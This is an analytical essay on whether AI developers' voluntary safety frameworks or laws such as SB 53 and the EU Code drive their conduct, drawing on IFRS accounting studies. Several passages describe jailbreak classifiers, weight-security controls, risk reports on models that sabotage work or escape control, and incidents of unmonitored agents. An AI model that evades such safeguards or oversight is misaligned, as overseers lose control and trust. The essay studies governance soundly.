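The late voluntary adopters' trading costs fell by 47 basis points when they switched. A study of only these companies could overstate the effect of IFRS, because companies chose when to switch, and a company that adopts stricter accounting by choice may also be hiring a better auditor, improving its governance or listing its shares on a more demanding exchange. This is self-selection, in which the companies that take up a practice differ from those that don't in ways that also affect the outcome.

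Daske and colleagues compared each company with itself over time to remove permanent differences between companies. This accounts for a company having always been unusually open, but not for it becoming more open in the year it adopted IFRS.

Self-selection can also reveal something about a company's motives. Christensen, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Incentives or Standards*, studied German companies for this reason. Voluntary adoption was legal and common in Germany before 2005, so a company that still used national rules when the mandate arrived had chosen not to switch. They compared how accounting quality changed among companies that had chosen IFRS and companies that had resisted it. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the resisters tended to have close relationships with banks and other insiders and faced little pressure to inform the wider market.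 The study found that such incentives influenced accounting quality, so a mandate may do little to improve the accounts of companies that had no reason to want the new standards.

### Serious adopters and label adopters

Even among companies that chose IFRS, some changed much more than others. *Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) separated "serious" adopters, for which IFRS was part of a broader effort to be more transparent, from "label" adopters, which took the name and changed little. It classified companies by changes in their incentives to report well, their actual reporting and their external reporting environment. The measure of incentives combined factors such as a company's size, debt, profitability, foreign sales and the share of its stock held by a few owners.

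On average, share liquidity and the cost of capital (the return investors demand for funding a company) often did not change around the time companies adopted IFRS voluntarily. But serious adopters' shares became more liquid and their cost of capital fell, while label adopters saw neither benefit. Daske and colleagues found a similar difference between the two groups when IFRS became compulsory.

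The serious adopters' gains can't be attributed to properly applied IFRS alone, because they also include the effects of everything else those companies did to become more transparent. The label adopters, which adopted the same standards but changed little else, are better evidence of what the standards do by themselves, and investors did not reward them.

To make this distinction for AI, researchers would need evidence from outside the framework, such as how many evaluators a developer employs or how long it gives outside testers to test a model. They would also have to classify developers before looking at the outcomes they want to explain. If they call a framework serious because the developer delayed a risky release, they cannot then use the delay to show that serious frameworks work.

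### Enforcement that arrived with the standards

The 2002 regulation required EU member states to take appropriate measures to enforce IFRS but let them choose the measures. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, used the resulting differences to separate the effect of the standards from that of enforcement. They surveyed national regulators and accounting specialists at PricewaterhouseCoopers to find out when each country had substantially tightened enforcement. They combined these dates with quarterly data on share trading in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. Their analysis of bid-ask spreads alone used 613,752 observations, each covering one company in one quarter.

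Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom tightened enforcement at about the time IFRS became compulsory. (The study groups Norway with the EU because it adopts the EU's capital-market rules.) Germany set up a panel that reviewed about 130 companies, around 15% of those listed, in each of its first two years and found errors in roughly a third of cases. In these five countries, liquidity rose by 18% to 23%. The other EU countries, taken together, showed no significant gain, and neither did IFRS countries outside the EU. A researcher who looked only at the EU average would have found an improvement and could easily have credited it to IFRS.

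Australia's experience suggests that the five countries' gains may not be explained just by strong legal systems that made companies follow the new standards. Australia's enforcement had long resembled Britain's, but it adopted IFRS without a comparable reform and saw no significant gain. The evidence within the EU is less clear, because in one version of the analysis liquidity also rose in well-regulated countries that had made no major enforcement reform. Christensen and colleagues suggest that smaller or more gradual reforms, like Denmark's, might explain this.

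Voluntary adopters' liquidity also rose when IFRS became compulsory, but only in the five countries that had tightened enforcement, and their gain was statistically indistinguishable from that of forced adopters. If the benefit had come from making companies easier to compare, voluntary adopters should have gained in other IFRS countries too. Forced adopters should have gained more if the benefit had come from combining new standards with new enforcement, since only they experienced both changes. Enforcement is therefore a good explanation for the voluntary adopters' puzzling gains in the 2008 study.

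Some countries adopted IFRS and tightened enforcement at different times. Sweden and Hong Kong adopted IFRS in 2005 and tightened enforcement in 2007 and 2008, while Turkey adopted IFRS in 2006 and tightened enforcement in 2008. Across the IFRS countries that reformed enforcement separately, liquidity rose by about 16% after the enforcement reform, with no significant gain from adopting IFRS. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 while keeping its national accounting standards, and liquidity there rose by about 15%.

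Other accounting scholars dispute how much this proves. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, argue that the same evidence points to both enforcement and IFRS. Christensen and colleagues accept that IFRS may have contributed to the gains, and that other reforms, such as tighter rules for auditors, may explain some of them. Testing whether standards and enforcement reinforce each other would require data from countries with every combination of the two, assigned independently, and no such data exist. In a later presentation, Leuz (2015) still maintained that there was no effect around the adoption of IFRS alone, even where institutions were strong.

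The evidence that the standards alone did not have a large effect is persuasive, because it covers several groups of companies and reforms at different dates. The evidence that enforcement was the cause is weaker, because governments chose when to reform and some also changed their audit rules.

### What carries over to AI frameworks

The check using early adopters applies directly to AI. If a developer already has a framework when a law requiring one takes effect, any change in its conduct at that point must have a cause other than adopting a framework, perhaps the penalties, the disclosure duties or the growing abilities of its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resemble the early voluntary adopters because they had frameworks before the EU's AI Act entered into force. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs six months afterward and are closer to the late voluntary adopters,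 although the Act alone does not require a framework.

California's law has the same confounding problem as the five European countries, because the duty to publish a framework and the penalties for breaking it began on the same day. The EU separated the two steps, as Sweden did with IFRS, so a change in conduct after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 would suggest that enforcement had an effect. But by then California's penalties already applied to the largest developers.

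The kind of enforcement also matters. The British accounting regulator acted on complaints before its reform. Afterward, it chose which companies to review and examined 200 to 300 reports a year. SB 53 doesn't set up routine reviews of whether developers follow their frameworks, so it is closer to the old British system. The gains in accounting are therefore a poor guide to what SB 53 will achieve. Illinois's annual audits will be a closer parallel.

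IFRS gave every company the same rules, though it left room for judgment in applying them. AI developers write their own frameworks, so their commitments may differ greatly. Label adoption is also harder to detect among AI developers, because a reader can spot vague promises in a framework but can't tell from the text whether the developer neglects the specific ones. There are also few equivalents of the German resisters, because most leading developers published frameworks before any law required them.

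The accounting studies covered thousands of companies, compared with about a dozen AI developers, but their samples were less informative than their size suggests. Every company in a country faced the same law, so the law's effects could be confused with those of anything else that happened there. When Daske and colleagues accounted for this by grouping their data by country, their results generally lost statistical significance. They also used differences in companies' fiscal years, because some companies published their first IFRS accounts months after others, but the estimated gains were smaller and often not significant. California's duties, by contrast, began on a single date for all covered developers. A company that later crosses the revenue threshold will start later, but its rapid growth might itself change how it tests its models.

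AI researchers also lack an outcome they can measure as often. Accounting researchers could observe bid-ask spreads every trading day, while a developer may decide to delay or withhold a model only a few times a year, often in private. Liquidity also responds mainly to the information available when people trade, whereas safety work has to begin before a duty takes effect because a developer must first hire evaluators and build tests.

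In that respect safety work is more like the cost of capital, which can change as soon as investors expect better accounts. In a simple comparison, Daske and colleagues found that forced adopters' cost of capital rose by 35 basis points relative to other companies in the year IFRS became compulsory. In a fuller analysis that dated the effect one year earlier, it fell by 26 basis points. A study of SB 53 could be just as sensitive to whether it dates the law's effect from enactment or from when the duties began.

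## Anthropic's separate voluntary and legal documents

Anthropic keeps its voluntary safety policy and its legal commitments in separate documents. It published the legal one, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage people's work or escape human control. In its announcement, Anthropic said the document would serve as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

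For a few practices, a researcher can subtract the legal commitments from the voluntary policy and credit the policy with whatever is left. But the separation is incomplete, because the policy doesn't strictly require some of the practices that most clearly go beyond the law, and at least one commitment has moved from the voluntary document to the legal one.

### Matching commitments to laws

METR (2025) published a template for safety frameworks that marks whether each clause derives from the EU rules, from SB 53 or from neither. A researcher can apply the same idea to an existing policy in four steps:

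1. List each commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and note whether Anthropic promises to do something or only aims to.
2. Check whether SB 53, the AI Act or the EU Code requires the practice itself, and not just a description of it.
3. Check whether the compliance framework promises the same practice. SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow that document, so a promise there is a legal duty even if the statute would have let Anthropic leave it out.
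4. Treat what remains as a commitment beyond the legal minimum.

Many commitments have to be split into parts before they can be matched to legal requirements, because a law may require a company to assess a risk but not to publish the assessment. The table shows the method applied to five commitments.

| Commitment in version 3.4 | Closest legal duty | Beyond the legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | SB 53: public summaries for new models, confidential ones on internal use. Code: safety reports on models | A public assessment of overall risk, weighed against benefits |
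| Obtain external review of Risk Reports in certain cases | SB 53: describe any use of third parties. Code: normally use independent evaluators for new models | Outside review of the company's own reasoning |
| Maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | All of it |
| Maintain "ASL-3" safeguards or better | AI Act: mitigate risks and secure models. SB 53: follow the compliance framework | Any specific safeguard that the compliance framework does not promise |
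| Commission a roughly annual outside check on whether Anthropic followed the policy's procedures | None in force | All of it |

The policy did not necessarily cause the conduct listed in the last column, since Anthropic's staff, its customers or another pledge might have led the company to do the same thing. Similarly, a match does not show that the law caused the conduct, since something else might also have been enough to cause it.

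New laws can remove items from the last column even if Anthropic revises nothing. The annual check may stay in that column after Illinois's audits begin, because those audits will test adherence to the legally required framework, not to a voluntary policy.

### What the law explains about Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy, which also dropped its commitment to pause. Each report must describe the threats the company considers, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The chapter builds its argument from eight numbered claims, discusses the argument's limitations and includes a review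 by Claude.

Anthropic might produce much of the analysis in its Risk Reports even without its voluntary policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) note that the information in Risk Reports appears broadly consistent with what SB 53's quarterly reports and the Code's safety reports call for. Once Anthropic has prepared those reports, writing a public one takes less work. The law may therefore contribute even to what Anthropic publishes voluntarily.

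The decision to publish is harder to credit to the law. SB 53 keeps the summaries on internal use confidential, while the policy requires public Risk Reports to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The August report also disclosed failures. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that appeared the day after the 186-page report, Anthropic revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists episodes that include agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

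SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, whereas the voluntary policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. These disclosures are therefore fairly good evidence that the policy affected what Anthropic told the public. The law may still have encouraged candor, because describing the safeguards while omitting a known gap could have broken SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

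The history of the reports also suggests that the policy prompted them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the work as practice for possible future obligations under the Responsible Scaling Policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised similar reports for all future models that were clearly more capable. Anthropic (2026) explained that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research, and that it did not want to rely only on subjective judgments. California had enacted SB 53 before the pilot report, so Anthropic may have been acting in anticipation of the law, but the reasons it gave at the time were about its own policy.

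### The Roadmap and the ASL-3 safeguards

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. No law requires one, so it is the simplest case for the matching method. But it is a weak test of whether the policy changes conduct, because Anthropic chooses the goals, can revise them, and judges whether it has met them. Anthropic must maintain the Roadmap and report its progress, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments".

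On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. This was less than six weeks after version 3.0 introduced the Roadmap, so much of the work was probably under way or planned when Anthropic set the goals. Stronger evidence would be a goal that Anthropic met by delaying or giving up a product launch, or one that it missed and reported as missed. The policy describes the Roadmap as a way to push through work that conflicts with commercial priorities, and neither goal clearly conflicted with them.

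Anthropic makes a much firmer promise about its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include classifiers, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the defenses, and security for model weights. Version 3.4 says Anthropic will maintain or improve them. But the AI Act separately requires Anthropic to mitigate systemic risks and secure its models, and the compliance framework describes its approach to both.

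If Anthropic still has these safeguards next year, either the policy or the law alone might have been enough to keep them in place. Its decision to adopt them in 2025, before SB 53 was law, is better evidence about the policy's effect.

### Where the two documents mix

Matching assumes that each commitment stays in one document, but Anthropic's commitment to security audits did not. Version 2.2 of the policy called for plans to audit the company's security program, including independent validation of its risk assessments, sample-based audits of its controls, and testing by prominent outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. The compliance framework has a more general passage, which says that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. *Silent Revision* found that Anthropic never connected the two documents on this point in its account of version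 3.0.

A researcher who starts from version 3.4 of the voluntary policy would find no such commitment and might credit any security audit to the law, although the promise appeared first in the voluntary policy. Starting from every past version would avoid this mistake, but the researcher would still have to judge whether the general passage continues the old promise or replaces it with a weaker one. *Silent Revision* initially classified the audit commitment as removed, and reclassified it as relocated only after further rounds of coding.

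Such moves are hard to date because Anthropic has withdrawn the first three of the four versions listed in the compliance framework's changelog from the portal where it publishes the document. Readers therefore can't tell from the portal whether the framework already contained the audit passage when Anthropic cut the older passage from its voluntary policy in February. If it did, Anthropic had a legal duty to keep the promise throughout. If Anthropic added the passage later, neither document contained the promise for a time. Changes to the voluntary policy are easier to trace because Anthropic keeps its old versions online and has published marked-up comparisons for most revisions.

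The changelog does show that revisions of the legal document have closely followed revisions of the voluntary one.

| Change to the voluntary policy | Next change to the compliance framework |
|---|---|
| February 24, 2026: complete rewrite (version 3.0) | March 2: revised risk tiers, with new ones for harmful manipulation |
| May 26: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (version 3.3) | June 8: revised threshold for the same weapons |
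| July 8: new threshold for automated research (version 3.4) | July 24: revised threshold for automated research, to match version 3.4 |

In July, Anthropic changed a threshold in its voluntary policy and copied the change into its compliance framework 16 days later. SB 53 now requires Anthropic to follow that framework, including the new threshold. The matching method would no longer count the threshold as voluntary because it also appears in a legal document. It makes more sense to credit the voluntary policy with the threshold's content and the law with making it enforceable.

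Risks covered only in the compliance framework give some evidence of what the law has added. The thresholds in version 3.4 of the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most likely of these additions to be an effect of the Code, because the Code includes it and SB 53 does not. Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced the compliance framework in December, but in March it added tiers for it that it called "nascent". The evidence that the law led Anthropic to cover cyberattacks is weaker, because Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it also studies cybersecurity risks outside the policy's thresholds.

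That page further blurs the distinction between the documents by presenting the compliance framework alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy as part of how Anthropic meets voluntary pledges, including the Seoul commitments. The policy also states that it may serve some regulatory requirements.

The ban on misleading statements also covers promises that appear only in the voluntary policy. Anthropic could drop its annual procedural check without breaking a framework duty, but it could face a deception claim if it said the checks were continuing. The policy similarly requires Anthropic to maintain the safeguards described in a Risk Report or report that they have changed.

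### Whether any law required METR's review

METR's October 2026 review is a useful test of the method because an outside review of a company's safety claims looks like something a regulator might order. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and expected later reviews to have different terms.

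No law in force appears to have required this review. SB 53 sets no minimum for outside assessment. The Code normally calls for independent evaluators to examine new models, whereas METR based this review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Illinois's audits will not begin for more than a year. SB 53 could have required the review indirectly if Anthropic had promised it in the compliance framework, but Anthropic's public summaries of that framework do not mention such a promise.

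The voluntary policy probably did not require it either. Version 3.4 requires external review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its board, can also request a review. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" comprehensive public reviews.

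The terms of METR's work also suggest that it was not the formal review the policy describes. The policy lets reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information, but Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic therefore went beyond both its legal duties and, unless the Trust had requested the review, its own firm commitments. The policy deserves some credit for stating the aim, and the practice predates SB 53's duties, since METR reviewed the pilot report in October 2025. Anthropic continued the practice after METR (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the first Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A company that wanted only publicity from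 outside review might have stopped then, although stopping after a critical review could also have looked bad.

Later reviews may have another cause. Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It cited its September commitment to stronger outside assessment and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work under the older terms.

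METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. The pledge to the White House may have been the reason for this deeper access, but anyone comparing only SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy would attribute it to the policy.

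### How OpenAI and Microsoft handle the overlap

OpenAI also has two documents, and it specifies the legal purposes of one more exactly. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It said the older Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach and would include practices that go beyond the law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the framework SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of the fuller framework the Code requires in Europe.

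Several passages in OpenAI's document closely follow the legal texts. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that meet SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Like the Code, the document covers harmful manipulation, but it describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. Anthropic's tiers for manipulation were also tentative, which makes it more likely that the Code led both companies to address the subject before they had a developed method.

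OpenAI's labels still apply to whole documents, not individual practices. The company says that the two frameworks overlap and together describe what it does, so a researcher has to match each practice separately, as with Anthropic. The wording of a promise can help. For example, the Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, so OpenAI could consult nobody and still follow it. If OpenAI does bring in outside evaluators, SB 53's duty to follow the framework can't explain the decision, but the Code's rules on independent evaluation or the company's own judgment could.

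Microsoft instead adapted its existing framework to the new rules. In February 2026, it changed a commitment to discuss possible improvements every six months to at least every twelve months, citing in its changelog an adjustment to "align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the Code both call for a review at least once a year, so Microsoft lowered a self-set commitment to the legal minimum. This doesn't show that its staff now discuss the framework less often. *Silent Revision* could trace the change by comparing two versions of one document, whereas tracing Anthropic's audit commitment meant searching a second document that the company had not pointed readers to.

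## Anthropic's 2025 safeguards and its 2026 withdrawal of the pause commitment

Anthropic made two major decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In May 2025, before the new legal duties applied in the EU or California, it released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026, with duties in force in both places, it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The dates suggest that something other than the arrival of the law explains the second decision.

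### What Anthropic installed in May 2025

The policy required stronger safeguards whenever Anthropic could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, was far enough below the weapons threshold not to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to give its next most advanced model the stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, even if it had not yet found them necessary. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different in performance from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it activated them as a precaution.

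The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate language models that screened users' questions and Claude's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's defenses, because building a weapon takes many steps over a long period and an attacker who extracts a single fact gains little. Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted customers could get exemptions.

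Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, which its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* outlines. For example, two people had to authorize access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The weights are so large that copying them under this limit would take a thief a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

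These measures had a price. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

### Whether the policy drove the work

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed its policy and concluded that it "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", giving the classifiers as its example. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is more useful because it explains how the policy could have had this effect. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the development of version 3.0.

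Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak "in the absence of something very much like the RSP". Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, but much of the difficulty was in coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose questions were wrongly blocked, decide on exemption requests, and ensure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a declared company goal and an executive responsible for meeting it. Karnofsky expects that without these, some teams would have made the effort and others wouldn't have, leaving the defenses weak.

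In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, so he is not a neutral witness. But he also expresses doubts about the policy's effects. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the energy it received, and he worries that the policy drew the security team toward protecting weights and away from many smaller improvements. Such a side effect suggests that staff were working toward the policy's goals and not just acting out of general caution.

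A serious rival explanation is that Anthropic was preparing for the AI Act. The Act had been in force since August 2024, and its duties to reduce risks and secure models would apply less than three months after the launch. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was public by March. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the code's final safety chapter went far beyond existing industry practice, so a developer had good reason to start early.

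However, Anthropic's plans were older than the draft. It had defined ASL-3 in considerable detail in September 2023. In October 2024, it published a non-binding design close to what it installed seven months later, with real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, special access for vetted partners and a rapid response to jailbreaks. The law also put little pressure on the exact date. The European Commission acknowledged in its *General FAQ* that signatories might need time to implement the Code fully, and it would not be able to fine them for more than a year. The coming law may have made the spending easier to approve, but it does not explain why Anthropic had chosen this design and tied it to this threshold so early.

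Reputation is harder to separate from the policy, because the policy was supposed to work through reputation. Karnofsky writes that in 2023 he thought companies would work to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. If Anthropic acted to protect its reputation, the policy may be the reason its reputation was at stake. Anthropic also had ordinary commercial reasons both for and against the classifiers. They cost money and annoyed some customers, but a weapons attack traced to Claude would have done the company far more damage.

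### The revision a week before the launch

The policy constrained Anthropic less on security. On May 14, 2025, about a week before activating the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the group of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic excluded every "sophisticated" insider, a term that covered anyone who had ongoing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

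Anthropic argued that the earlier scope did not match the danger. It was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it considered more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic adopted it just when the stricter standard would have become a problem. Karnofsky recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably would have met the looser interpretation even without the new limits on outgoing data.

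So on this point Anthropic changed the policy to fit what it could do. It had made a similar change in March 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. These revisions suggest that the text mattered inside the company, since a developer that ignored its policy would not have needed to amend it. But they show that a researcher can't count Anthropic's compliance in May 2025 as compliance with the policy as it stood in April.

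### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI introduced safeguards against biological misuse in the summer of 2025, under its Preparedness Framework. If a developer with a different policy did much the same thing as Anthropic, perhaps neither policy was necessary to bring about the safeguards. Anthropic notes that some other companies have built classifiers for biological weapons "in a similar vein" to its own.

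The comparison can't support that conclusion, because OpenAI had a framework too. Both companies had promised stronger safeguards for models that could help with biological weapons, so they might have acted similarly because both promises worked or because both companies were worried about the same danger. OpenAI acted later than Anthropic, when the European duties were closer, so it is harder to rule out that OpenAI was preparing for those duties or following Anthropic's example. If Anthropic is right that its policy encouraged OpenAI to adopt a framework, some of OpenAI's conduct may also be an effect of Anthropic's policy.

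A developer with equally capable models and no framework would make a better comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. But these three work under different laws and have released many of their models for download. Once users run a model on their own computers, its developer can't make them keep a classifier on.

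The policy probably explains much of the strength and timing of Anthropic's classifiers. It explains less of why Anthropic had any protection against biological misuse at all, since caution or the AI Act would probably have led to some before long. Installing the classifiers also did not guarantee that they always worked, as the eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows.

### What the pause commitment required

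When Anthropic introduced its policy in 2023, it explained that the safety levels system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress in building them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The passage appears in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a forum post from the time. Later versions spelled out the consequences and the exceptions. The table compares the last version before the change with version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026.

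| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, which is not yet in place | Pause training until it is | No equivalent promise |
| A released model lacks the safeguards it needs, and no stopgap is adequate | Withdraw it and offer a less capable model | No equivalent promise |
| A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act | Anthropic does not commit to the strictest safeguards on its own |
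| Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model | No special rule | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that case | No special rule | Delay as needed to match them |

Anthropic therefore gave up the general promise but kept two narrow ones. Both cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, so neither applies to ordinary releases. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

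No framework law required the promise that Anthropic dropped. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to risk and follow that description. Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the Code's safety chapter, comes closer to requiring such a promise. A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include withholding or recalling the model. But the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and they need not match the thresholds in any voluntary policy. As a signatory, Anthropic still has a duty to hold back in some circumstances, but it has largely defined those circumstances itself.

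### The arguments over version 3.0

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also argued that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results remained unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. The company could add safeguards on the basis of this uncertain evidence, but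 could hardly use it to persuade governments or competitors to stop.

Finally, Anthropic thought it might not be able to build the next level of safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

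Karnofsky also argues that the old promise was doing harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready without a pause or something close to one. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a central aim of such policies, and he does not believe that a policy of this kind would make any leading developer pause for long.

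One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argued that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the revision as a question of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

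Williams and Freund, in their commentary for GovAI, expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that Anthropic would get the same reaction by admitting high risk in a published report. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that if the problem is that acting alone puts any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

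Even so, they came to view the revision more favorably than they had at first. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the exception for competitors' conduct, or dropped it openly. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer dropping the promise openly, partly because they already thought an actual pause was unlikely and partly because Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place.

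### Whether the law contributed

In December 2025, two months before version 3.0, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. Competition then became its main reason for abandoning the pause commitment. The two positions are compatible, because the December statement was about transparency practices, such as publishing a framework and reporting test results. Anthropic also withdrew the commitment openly, publishing its reasons and a record of the change. SB 53 did not require this explanation, because the policy was not Anthropic's compliance framework. Even if the commitment had been in that framework, Anthropic could have dropped it by publishing a justification.

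The law could still have contributed by making the voluntary promise seem dispensable. Good evidence for this would be an internal memo recommending that Anthropic rely on the Code's rule about unacceptable risk, or a version of the compliance framework that added the pause promise as the voluntary policy dropped it. Outsiders cannot easily check for such a version because Anthropic has withdrawn the framework's early versions from its portal. Anthropic's public statements suggest otherwise. It complained that governments had acted too slowly and that safety had little federal support, which is an argument about missing laws. Having a separate legal document may have made it easier to rewrite the voluntary one so extensively, but that is a smaller role.

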